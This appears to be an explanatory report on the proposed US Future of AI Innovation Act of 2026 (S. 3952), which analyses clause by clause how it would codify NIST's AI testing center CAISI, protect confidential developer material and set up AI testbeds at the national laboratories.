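# The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 and the effort to write CAISI into law

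## What is CAISI, and what does it mean to codify it?

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) is a bill before the United States Senate. Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, introduced it on 26 February 2026. Its cosponsors are Maria Cantwell of Washington and John Hickenlooper of Colorado, both Democrats, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican. The bill's first subtitle would give a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal office that tests AI models. It would also create testbeds, facilities for rigorous and repeatable testing of AI systems, with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Other provisions cover prize competitions, public datasets and cooperation with allies on AI standards.

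The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has kept it but renamed it twice. Congress has never passed a law establishing it. Codifying CAISI means passing such a law, so that its existence depends on an act of Congress rather than an executive branch decision.

### A measurement agency that tests AI models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST (2026) describes itself as the country's lead agency for measurement science and standards. It produces reference materials, methods for calibrating instruments, and technical guidelines in fields such as cybersecurity. NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI model, recall one or fine its maker. The standards it helps to write are agreed specifications or test methods, and most are voluntary,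 meaning that no one has a legal duty to follow them.

One reason to give AI testing to an agency that has no power to act on the results is that the tests are still immature. A test of whether a model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon needs to give the same answer when a second laboratory runs it, and designing such a test is measurement work. President Joe Biden took roughly this view in his executive order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its first principle was that AI must be safe and secure, and Biden wrote that this requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations".

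The other part is probably access to models, which CAISI gets through voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. A company has less to fear from lending a model to an office that cannot punish it. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, made this pitch at an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying that people want a place to go to ask whether a model is safe, and adding, "And we're not going to regulate it."

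CAISI's role is far from ordinary safety regulation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November 2026 carried by ABC News, draws a comparison with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards for vehicles. CAISI can test an AI model if the developer provides access, but it cannot prescribe anything.

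Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI, sees CAISI's model evaluations as tools for existing regulators. At a House hearing in early 2026, he called them essential to "a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On this view, CAISI works out how to test a model, and the agencies that already regulate medicines, aircraft or banks decide how to act on the results in their own fields. This arrangement depends on those agencies choosing to use the evaluations, because CAISI cannot require them to.

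### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page. The Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, published Biden's order on 1 November, the same month. MeriTalk summarized the institute's aim as leading US efforts on AI safety and trust, including the evaluation of advanced models.

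President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January. The new order required a review of all the actions that agencies had taken under the old one. The new administration kept the institute, although no law required it to.

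On 29 May 2025, the news outlet Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the administration was about to choose that name for the institute. A source who had seen a draft press release told Axios that the office would keep largely the same responsibilities. On Tuesday, 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety". The surviving copy of his announcement, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, is undated. The date given here comes from *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation posted on 4 June.

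Lutnick's stated reason was that national security had for too long served as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He promised that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. This described the institute poorly, since it had no regulatory authority and its guidelines were not binding. But his statement made it fairly clear what the administration wanted from the office.

The new mission had six tasks:

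- to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
- to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition;
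- to look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave;
- to coordinate with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The office's mission changed, but less than its new name suggested. The most notable additions were the rivalry with foreign AI and the campaign against foreign regulation, which gave the office a more national purpose than its original name had implied. The core testing work continued. A statement in MacKenzie's post for Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", and Obernolte later said that the office had had "many of the same functions" under both presidents.

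The office was renamed again in 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 29 September Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the requirement covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

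Unlike Lutnick's announcement, this change seems to have come with little publicity, and its exact date is unclear. NIST was still using the name CAISI when it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026. On 8 November the Associated Press called the office CAISSI and wrote that it had been CAISI "until recently". NIST most likely changed the name in October, to follow the order. The office's duties hardly changed. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most writing about the office, including the Senate bill, still uses CAISI.

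### What a law would add

A cabinet secretary has wide freedom to organize a department within the laws that govern it. This freedom allowed one administration to create this office without a vote in Congress, and the next to rename it and rewrite its tasks by press release. With only the president's permission, a future secretary could close the office, move its staff elsewhere in NIST, or end the testing and keep only the work on standards.

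CAISI's lines of authority are just as loosely defined, because no law specifies whom its officials should report to. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Section 101 of S. 3952 would replace some of this discretion with duties. It would add section 22B to the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act, the law that governs NIST. Section 22A already covers NIST's work on AI standards, but the office has no legal mandate of its own. Under the new section, the director of NIST "shall establish" a center on AI within the institute no later than 90 days after the bill becomes law. The center would be named the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. Its mission would be to help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for "the robust assessment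 of artificial intelligence systems".

Each "shall" takes a choice away from the executive branch. After enactment, an administration that wanted to close the center, move it out of NIST or change its official name would have to ask Congress to change the law. The mission would also be harder to redirect, though the sentence defining it is broad enough to allow very different programs. Section 101 sets no rules for choosing the center's head and no staffing level, so an administration could obey the text and still run a weak office.

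Section 101 does not mention the office that exists today. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), a release from Young's office, says that the bill "formally establishes" CAISI, and everyone seems to assume that the present office would become the new one. That is surely the intention, but the section has no clause that transfers the current staff or agreements.

If the bill passed as written, CAISSI would also have to become CAISI again, at least in law. Trump's September order applies to non-statutory documents, and a name in an act of Congress is statutory.

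The September order illustrates what a president can and cannot do alone. It changed the words on federal websites within weeks but could not change the legal definition of artificial intelligence, which Congress wrote into the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for its national AI program: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The order therefore defines Super Intelligence as anything that meets that definition, which S. 3952 also uses. According to *The government stops saying AI* (2026), on the commentary site Inside the Suits, the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to send him proposed legislation with a definition of Super Intelligence, which only Congress could enact. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has already promised that Congress will not adopt the term for AI in general.

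Obernolte wants to codify CAISI for the sake of continuity. He said at the hearing that it is "unhealthy" for each new president's team to start its own agency, and that the government needs an office with a long-term mission. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that codification is important to the administration's AI agenda, but said CAISI should concentrate on what NIST does well, meaning standards. Lutnick's earlier list had given at least as much space to testing models for national security threats. A statute would have to settle on wording for the office's purpose, which the two officials have described rather differently. S. 3952 stresses voluntary best practices, which is closer to Kratsios's description.

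### A law is not a budget

Young's office says the bill would "authorize" CAISI. In Congress, an authorization is a law that creates a program or permits spending on it. A separate law, called an appropriation, supplies the money, usually for a single year. Different committees write the two laws, and passing one does not oblige Congress to pass the other.

An office created by law can still close if Congress stops funding it, as the Office of Technology Assessment did in 1995. Congress had passed the law creating it in 1972 to get advice on science and technology for its members. Congress never repealed that law, so the office still exists on paper, but it has no staff or money.

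CAISI, by contrast, has no law of its own but does have money, about $10 million a year according to the Associated Press. Congress can fund this kind of work because NIST has general legal authority to do research and develop standards. Section 101 specifies no amount for the center, so enacting it would not by itself increase that funding. It might help indirectly, because appropriators find it easier to defend money for a program that Congress has approved by name. House rules also generally discourage spending on programs without an authorization, although the House often waives them. The advantage would be modest, and Congress would still have to decide the center's funding each year.

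### How a Senate bill becomes law

After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings on it or, more often, do nothing. If the chair wants to advance the bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose and vote on amendments and then decide whether to report the bill to the full Senate. The full Senate can then pass an uncontroversial bill in minutes by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks that route, and ending debate on a contested bill usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. The House of Representatives must then pass the identical text. The president can sign or veto the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A bill that hasn't finished this process when a two-year Congress ends dies, and its supporters must reintroduce it. The current Congress, the 119th, ends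 on 3 January 2027.

Sponsors of small bills often avoid a separate floor fight by attaching them to a larger bill that Congress feels bound to pass, especially the annual defense policy bill. The act's sponsors tried this with the 2024 version. According to the Axios article *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, the Senate Commerce Committee approved that version, but it didn't make it into the defense bill after a few Republican senators objected. One of them was Ted Cruz of Texas, who now chairs the committee.

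S. 3952 went to that same committee on the day Young introduced it. The legislation tracker Modern Action shows the bill still there and lists the latest step as an order for a "star print", a corrected reprint of the text.

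## What would the bill have CAISI do, and what powers would it lack?

The Senate ordered the star print on 19 March 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Its Section 101, which covers CAISI, differs from the version the Senate Commerce Committee posted in February by only one capital letter, in the phrase "Federal Government".

Section 101 gives its main duties to the director of NIST, not to the head of the center. Under current law, the president appoints NIST's director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the Secretary of Commerce (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The bill mentions a director of the center only in section 104, among officials who may not spend the Department of Energy's money. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had no permanent leader, and section 101 would not require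 anyone to appoint one.

### Helping others write best practices

The 90-day deadline for establishing the center is easy to meet because CAISI already exists, though it would be tight for a new federal office. The center would help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices and could pass them to standards development organizations, the mostly private bodies in which engineers from companies, universities and governments negotiate technical standards.

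Best practices for assessment are recommendations on how to run a test, such as how often to repeat it or what to compare the result with. CAISI already writes such guidance. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comment on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much AI changes what people can do. To measure it, a researcher might give a group of novices a task and an AI model, give a similar group the same task with only a search engine, and compare their performance.

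Voluntary guidance sometimes becomes binding later, as when an agency writes it into a purchasing contract or a regulator adopts it in a rule. But other parts of government hold those powers, and section 101 does not require anyone to use them.

Section 101 has no sunset, or expiry date, whereas the testbed program in section 102 would end after seven years.

### Seventeen functions

The bill lists the center's functions from (A) to (Q). The groups in this table are not in the bill, and some functions would fit in more than one.

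| Subject | Functions | What CAISI would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | A, B, F, Q | Assess AI systems and write guidelines for developing and using them securely. Support red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm. Catalog existing metrics and check whether they work. Identify techniques and metrics that promote AI development. |
| Security | C, D, J, K, L, O | Publish tools and guidelines for protecting the systems that train models. Set up blue-teaming, which helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. Examine safeguards against cyberattacks and against the use of AI to develop weapons. Provide a toolkit for handling cyber incidents. Study weak points in the hardware supply chain. |
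| Synthetic content | E | Develop ways to detect, authenticate and label AI-generated or altered material, and evaluate software that does this. |
| International work | G, part of B | Work with foreign counterparts on compatible research and testing, and with allies on building test environments. |
| Help to federal agencies | H, I, P | Produce resources for agencies that run their own evaluations. Hold meetings with agencies and companies twice a year. Examine how the government could use AI against fraud. |
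| Outliers | M, N | Keep a list of high-priority occupations for AI training, in consultation with the Secretary of Labor. Develop best practices on the quality of scientific data for training models. |

Function (A), the closest to the testing that CAISI does now, covers assessments that use "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". This hardly restricts the testing of models that anyone can download, because CAISI doesn't need permission to test them. CAISI could probably also test commercial models through an ordinary paid account, although "information" is an odd word for access to a running model. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, or one without its usual safeguards.

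Section 101 puts less emphasis on dangerous capabilities than CAISI's present mission does. That mission includes testing models for national security threats, and none of the section's seventeen functions includes that task. Function (K) mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but it has CAISI examine safeguards and best practices rather than measure what a model can do. It also refers to the "unintended use" of AI to develop such threats, which presumably means uses that the developer did not intend. The new section defines "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, but never uses the term.

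CAISI could still test for dangerous capabilities. Function (A) is broad enough to cover that testing, and the list of seventeen functions is not exhaustive, because the bill says only that CAISI's functions "include" them. The testbed section is more explicit about offensive cyber capabilities and weapons. But a future NIST director could end CAISI's national security testing, assign it other functions on the list, and still comply with section 101.

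The security functions lean toward defense. CAISI would "support" red-teaming but "establish" blue-teaming capabilities. The bill defines blue-teaming as evaluating vulnerabilities and offering fixes to those who need an independent review of a system's security. Function (C) includes protection from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. It is also the only function that expressly has CAISI publish anything, specifically tools and guidelines. The Associated Press reported that the office had stopped publishing its research. Section 101 would not require it to resume, or to release the results of a particular evaluation.

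Function (E) covers more than deepfakes. The bill's definition of synthetic content includes anything that algorithms have "significantly modified", so a heavily edited photograph could count. Its definition of watermarking, which means embedding information about where content came from, includes text and software code.

Function (L) contains a drafting error. It has CAISI prepare its incident toolkit with the head of the "Cybersecurity and Information Security Agency", which does not exist. The drafters meant the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the mistake remains in the star print, a corrected reprint of the bill. A committee markup would be the natural place to fix it.

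In their summary of the bill, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, the sponsors promise that the office will develop "clear transparency documentation standards" for AI systems, but none of the functions in section 101 mentions them. The summary was probably adapted from an older one, since the heading above that promise still uses the name AI Safety Institute.

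Seventeen functions are a lot for a small office, and some, such as the list of occupations, have little to do with testing AI. In practice, NIST's director would have wide freedom to choose among them. Most have CAISI examine, support or coordinate something, with no deadline or minimum amount of work. Only the twice-yearly meetings have a schedule. A lawsuit over neglect of the other functions would probably fail, because courts usually order an agency to act only when a law requires a specific step. It would mostly be up to the congressional committees to notice any neglect and object.

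### Who would take part

Within 180 days of enactment, NIST's director would also have to set up a consortium to support the center. Its members would come from universities, federal laboratories, civil society and companies of all sizes, including companies that use AI systems without building them. The director would have to consult the consortium at least once a quarter.

NIST already runs an AI consortium, so the bill would make an existing practice compulsory. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, mentions his organization's membership in a statement the Senate Commerce Committee published with the sponsors' summary. The bill doesn't require a balanced membership and has no rule on conflicts of interest, so companies whose models CAISI tests could supply most of the advice on how to test them.

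Each year the director would have to send the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee a report summarizing what the consortium's members had contributed. Section 101 requires no regular report on CAISI's own evaluations or spending, though Congress would presumably find one more useful.

The director would also have to support the development of "voluntary, consensus-based technical standards" for testing the components of AI systems. Consensus-based means that the participants must broadly agree on a standard before anyone publishes it. The bill suggests six subjects:

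- the physical infrastructure for training models, including cloud computing;
- the infrastructure for running AI systems;
- training data;
- the data that testers use to evaluate finished systems;
- trained or partly trained models, and the software built on them;
- testing that involves people working with the system.

The director must contribute to such standards but may choose which of these subjects to address. Because the subjects include partly trained models, a standard could cover checks on a model during training as well as just before release.

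Section 101 would bar any entity owned, controlled or influenced by the government of a "covered nation" from using CAISI's resources. The term comes from defense procurement law and means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. CAISI could still download and test a Chinese model, because the restriction covers only these entities' use of the center's resources.

The bill's definition of foreign control may cover fewer companies than the sponsors expect. It requires that a foreign government have the power, whether or not it has ever used it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. This language suits defense contractors, but a software company with Chinese state investors and no access to classified information could argue that it is not covered. NIST's director would have to work with other agencies to write criteria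 for deciding such cases, but the criteria could not go beyond the definition. The bill also does not explain what counts as a resource, though the term can hardly include guidelines on a public website.

### Staff and money

Section 302 would make it easier for NIST to hire people with rare technical skills. Since August 2022, NIST has been able to appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside ordinary civil service rules. Their pay is capped at a level tied to the vice president's salary, according to govinfo's text of the current law. The cap is generous by government standards, but leading AI companies pay their senior researchers far more.

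The bill would raise the cap from 15 to 30 and extend the power until 30 December 2035. The extension may matter more than the higher cap, because the present power expires on 9 August 2027, about eight months from now. But the cap applies to NIST as a whole, and section 302 reserves no places for CAISI, so NIST's director could use all the new places for experts in quantum computing or semiconductors.

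Section 303, by contrast, would make outside help more cumbersome to use. It covers "temporary fellows", defined as anyone who works for an agency without being a federal employee, including contractors and consultants. Before a fellow did any work under the act on AI or other emerging technologies, the fellow and the agency head would both have to certify that the work did not include "inherently governmental functions". These are tasks that the law reserves for federal employees because they involve exercising the government's authority, such as deciding policy. The agency head would then have 30 days to send a copy of the certification to the White House budget office and the leaders of four congressional committees.

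The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, would audit the use of these fellows each year, counting them, describing their work, identifying who pays them and checking whether the agency had complied. Who pays them matters because outside organizations sometimes cover the salaries of experts who work temporarily in government, which could give an AI company or advocacy group influence over policy.

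The burden on CAISI could be considerable. The definition has no exception for small jobs, so a consultant who came in for two days to help design a test would need a certificate. The agency head may well be the Secretary of Commerce, because the bill borrows a definition of "agency" that refers to whole departments. Running a test is probably not an inherently governmental function, but deciding what the government concludes from it might be, so CAISI would need to keep that decision with its own employees.

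The star print, like the introduced text, authorizes no money for CAISI. Neither version even includes the phrase "such sums as may be necessary", which Congress often uses instead of a dollar figure. Without a larger appropriation, CAISI would have to fund the consortium, meetings and other new work from its existing budget. Lekas, who supports the bill, said that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times CAISI's staff and funding. The bill would give CAISI the "needed authorities" he praised, but it would not directly narrow that gap.

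### No new enforcement authority

Under subsection (g), the new section would not give NIST's director "any enforcement authority" that did not exist on the day before enactment. Because NIST is not a regulator, CAISI could not compel an AI developer to do anything.

CAISI could not demand a model for testing or subpoena a company's internal safety results. If it found a problem, it could not order a fix or delay the model's release. Section 101 sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part or withdraws halfway through a test because it dislikes the early results.

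Nothing else in the section grants such powers, but the clause would stop a later administration from claiming that a duty to assess AI systems implies a right to obtain them. It also reassures companies, and senators who would vote against a new regulator. The clause applies only to this section, so Congress could still give CAISI enforcement powers in another law, and other agencies would keep the powers they have.

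All testing under S. 3952 is voluntary, but one of the bill's sponsors, Senator Cantwell, has since called for more. On 7 October 2026, seven months after the bill, she set out six principles for governing AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes them as a response to catastrophic risks and other harms, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) calls them principles for regulation by Congress.

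### What a company could keep confidential

CAISI would have no power to demand models, so it would need companies to trust it enough to share them. Subsection (f) is meant to build that trust by protecting what they hand over.

Section 101 would protect confidential content from companies in part by exempting it from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The contributing company would decide what is confidential, because the exemption covers content "as deemed confidential by the contributing private sector person". FOIA already exempts records that another law keeps secret, under section 552(b)(3) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Laws passed since 2009 must cite that paragraph to qualify, and section 101 does.

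FOIA already has a separate exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which would probably cover much of what a developer gives to CAISI. But if a requester sues over material withheld under that exemption, the agency has to show the court that the material is confidential. Under S. 3952, the company's label would apparently be enough to withhold it. The bill has no criteria for applying the label and no procedure for challenging it. This gives companies a strong incentive to cooperate, but also a reason to label everything, including embarrassing material that contains no secrets.

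Subsection (f) also allows only the company and "the Center" to access confidential content that the company has voluntarily provided. This would seem to exclude NIST's other laboratories, even though section 101 requires CAISI to coordinate with them. The equivalent rule for the testbeds, in section 102, gives access to NIST as a whole.

Read literally, the restriction would also bar the Secretary of Commerce and the White House from seeing a company's marked material. Former officials have described informal reporting to a White House office. The bill does not address that reporting, but CAISI's staff could not lawfully share marked material with that office.

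The director may still release information to companies, the public and other agencies if it is "aggregated" and "deidentified", meaning that it combines several sources and does not identify them. This would work well for a report on common weaknesses in fifty commercial chatbots, but poorly for the most capable models, because so few companies make them that readers could often guess which company was involved.

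### A worked example

Suppose a developer lends CAISI a new, unreleased model to test for hacking ability, and CAISI finds that the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

Function (A) of S. 3952 would permit the test, but nothing in the bill would require the developer to offer the model or CAISI to accept it. Section 101 has no provisions on agreements with developers, so CAISI and the developer would have to negotiate the terms, as they do now. On 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before a model's release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* adds that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Such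 versions are useful in a hacking test because a model that refuses to help shows little about what it could do if someone got around the refusal.

A test of this kind might also fall under a voluntary framework for testing advanced models that the White House finalized in August 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the framework. Outsiders therefore could not check whether its terms were compatible with the bill's.

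The bill allows a developer to mark the model and all accompanying documents as confidential before a test begins, and it requires CAISI to respect that marking, however broad it is.

The bill could also limit who carries out the test. Under the May agreements, evaluators from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. This makes sense because many of the government's best hackers work for the intelligence agencies and the military. But the bill allows only the developer and the center to have access to marked material, and the text has no exception for when the developer consents.

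There are ways around this. Another agency could formally lend its expert to CAISI, which might make that person part of the center. The developer could leave the model unmarked, or give the other agency access directly, since nothing prevents a company from sharing its own property. Still, it would be strange for a law meant to secure CAISI's position to cast doubt on one of its current working methods. This looks like a drafting mistake, and an exception for consent would fix it.

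The bill gives CAISI little direction on what to do with test results. It sets no threshold at which an ability counts as dangerous, and it does not require CAISI to write a report or even to inform the developer, though CAISI is free to inform the developer and obviously would. Under the blue-teaming function, CAISI could also offer help with safeguards, which the developer would be free to decline.

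It is much less clear whether CAISI could warn other agencies. The restriction on access covers content that the developer "voluntarily provided", which includes the model and the documents that came with it. It may not cover the finding, because CAISI's own staff produced it. If that reading is right, CAISI could tell CISA or the National Security Agency that the model can break into networks, as long as it did not hand over the model or the documents.

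The bill could also be read more strictly. It expressly permits the director to give other agencies aggregated and deidentified information, a permission that would be largely pointless if CAISI could share all its findings. A finding about one named model is neither aggregated nor deidentified. An agency that received the warning would also want to see the commands the model had used, and the developer could argue that those records reveal the confidential model itself.

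The permissive reading fits the words better, because the restriction refers only to what the company has provided. But a cautious government lawyer might well advise the strict reading, because CAISI depends on developers' goodwill and a developer that felt betrayed could refuse to lend its next model. It would be safest to settle the matter in advance, with a term in the agreement that leaves serious findings unmarked. The bill allows this but does not require it.

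The answer might be different for a particular flaw that the model exploited. If the model got into the network through a previously unknown weakness in a widely used firewall, CAISI would have much stronger grounds for reporting that weakness to CISA and the firewall's maker, because the flaw is in another company's product.

The public would probably learn nothing unless the developer or CAISI chose to publish. A journalist could file a FOIA request for the result, but the exemption covers "any confidential content" and omits the words "voluntarily provided". The developer could therefore try to mark the finding, as well as the model, as confidential, and NIST would have little reason to resist.

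The developer could release the model the next day without fixing anything, and CAISI could not stop it. Other officials may have relevant powers. For example, the Commerce Department's export control bureau can restrict some transfers of technology abroad. But those officials would have to know about the finding, and under the strict reading CAISI could not tell them. A short amendment could fix this by allowing CAISI to share findings of serious national security risk with named agencies that accept the same duty of confidentiality.

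## How would the AI testbeds at the national laboratories work?

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors, mostly universities and companies, operate nearly all of them. Some of the laboratories can run AI tests that CAISI cannot. The laboratories have several of the world's fastest supercomputers, and three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design nuclear weapons. Grading a chatbot's answer about warhead design requires knowing the correct answer, which is secret and which few people outside these laboratories know.

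Sections 102 to 105 of the U.S. Senate bill would create a joint testing program with the laboratories. The program would not need a new building. The bill allows a testbed to be "virtual or otherwise", so one could be a room with a robot, or a software copy of a power company's network that an AI model tries to break into.

### Who would run it

The director of NIST and the Secretary of Energy would have to establish the program jointly within a year of enactment. They would coordinate with the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. The program's partners would include NSF's pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data.

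In its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on risks from advanced AI, criticized the same arrangement in the 2024 version of the bill. It wanted one official in charge, and suggested NIST's director, which would make it clearer who was responsible if nothing happened. But the laboratories answer to the Secretary of Energy, and NIST's director cannot give them orders, so some kind of joint leadership is probably unavoidable. The bill has no rule for settling disagreements between the two, and adding one would help.

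The officials could also meet the deadline without building much. Section 102 lets them use a program that existed on the day before enactment, and requires them to use "existing solutions" as far as practicable. They might rename the laboratories' current AI testing and sign a joint agreement to cover it.

### What it would have to do

Section 102 permits the program to draw on computers, testbeds and experts from the laboratories, NIST, NSF and private companies. Most of the program's other activities are mandatory, although the text qualifies several of them with the word "practicable".

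The program would have to develop automated, reproducible tests. An automated test runs without a person directing each step, so a tester can repeat it whenever a developer updates a model.

The two officials would also have to work out how much computing power the tests need, look for ways to reduce it, and develop tests that use high, medium and low amounts of it. A low-compute test might be a few hundred multiple-choice questions about virology. In a high-compute test, an AI agent might spend days trying to break into a simulated network, and the testers might repeat the exercise a hundred times to find out how often the agent succeeds. Small companies and universities could afford to run only the first kind. A low-compute test is most useful when it predicts the result of a high-compute one, and the laboratories, with their supercomputers, are a sensible place to run both and check whether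 it does.

Security gets priority. The program would have to look for "security vulnerabilities" in AI systems, including with respect to:

- the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously;
- weaknesses in the software that AI systems depend on;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and threats to critical infrastructure and energy security;
- any other capability that either official considers necessary.

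The bill uses "vulnerabilities" loosely here. The word usually means flaws, such as one that lets an attacker take over a chatbot, but the bill applies it to dangerous capabilities, such as a model's skill at hacking. Still, this is the bill's clearest instruction to test for dangerous capabilities, and CAISI's own list of functions has no such instruction.

For these tests, the program could use classified testbeds at the laboratories or set up new ones where necessary. The bill does not describe how a classified test would work. Most likely, the developer would supply a copy of the model, the laboratory would install it on an isolated computer, and specialists with security clearances would question it and compare its answers with secret information. Secrecy rules would limit what they could tell the developer, perhaps to little more than which kind of answer is a problem. A second laboratory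 with the right clearances could repeat the test, but the public could not. This secrecy fits poorly with the bill's definition of a testbed, which requires testing to be "transparent".

The provision on biology is weaker. It requires the officials only to "take under consideration" whether their tests apply to AI systems trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. Researchers use these systems to design new proteins, and the drafters worried that the systems could also help someone create a pandemic or a biological weapon. A test written for chatbots may be useless here, because a model that outputs protein sequences cannot answer a question about how to grow a virus. Under the bill, the officials could conclude that their tests don't apply to these systems and not develop better ones.

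Finally, the program would have to organize a hackathon, an event at which participants look for security flaws in AI systems. The bill sets no date or minimum size, and one event would be enough. A hackathon is hard to reproduce, but participants may find failures that nobody had thought to test for, and the laboratories could then write automated tests for them.

### An offer to companies

Under section 102(i), the program would offer voluntary testing to companies that sell foundation models. It would also offer testing to companies that sell robots or virtual agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) if those products contain foundation models. The tests would cover models that work with text, images, audio, video, software code or a mixture.

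The offer is to "test foundation models", so on a literal reading a robot maker could have only the foundation model inside its robot tested. Testing the model alone would miss a lot, because a model that describes a kitchen correctly may still drive a robot's arm into someone standing there. The general program covers "artificial intelligence systems", so the laboratories could test the whole robot under that program.

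The Future of Life Institute warned that participation might be low because the tests are voluntary. The concern is reasonable, since a company that expects a bad result can stay away, and under section 102(k), nothing in section 102 requires anyone to disclose information. But a developer cannot get a classified assessment of nuclear risk anywhere else. The most careful developers would probably volunteer for that, and some already have. The tests appeal less to an ordinary chatbot or robot company, which could hire a private tester instead and would get no government certificate to show its customers.

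### Three deadlines and an odd way to measure success

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the officials would have until 1 January 2028 to start the program. They would have to evaluate it within three years of its start, so by 1 January 2031 at the latest, and send the results to Congress. The program would end on 1 January 2034, seven years after enactment, unless Congress renewed it.

Section 105 requires a separate progress report on the details and total value of the agreements under which the laboratories are paid. The report is due within a year of enactment, which is also the deadline for starting the program. If officials took the whole year to start it, they would have almost nothing to report, and section 105 does not require a second report.

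In the later evaluation, the officials would judge the program by how well it encouraged collaboration and by its effect on the "integration and use" of AI. They would not have to report whether the tests had found any dangerous capabilities, or whether a developer had fixed anything as a result, so a program that encouraged collaboration but found nothing could score well. The officials could include this information anyway, and Congress would have good reason to ask for it.

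### Who pays the laboratories

The bill authorizes no money for the testbeds. Section 104(b) would require NIST, NSF and "any other applicable entities" that receive the laboratories' computing power, expertise or other resources to pay for them through a reimbursable agreement, a contract in which one agency covers another's costs. Section 104(d) would bar the Secretary of Commerce and the directors of NIST, CAISI and NSF from using the "monetary resources" of the Department of Energy or its laboratories.

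The laboratories already work with other agencies in much the same way. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science*, its laboratories recover the full cost of outside work, plus a 1 percent administrative charge in effect since 1 October 2025. The office oversees ten of the 17 laboratories, and in fiscal year 2024 they received about $1.26 billion for such work from companies, universities, states and other federal agencies. CAISI's entire budget would be less than 1 percent of that amount.

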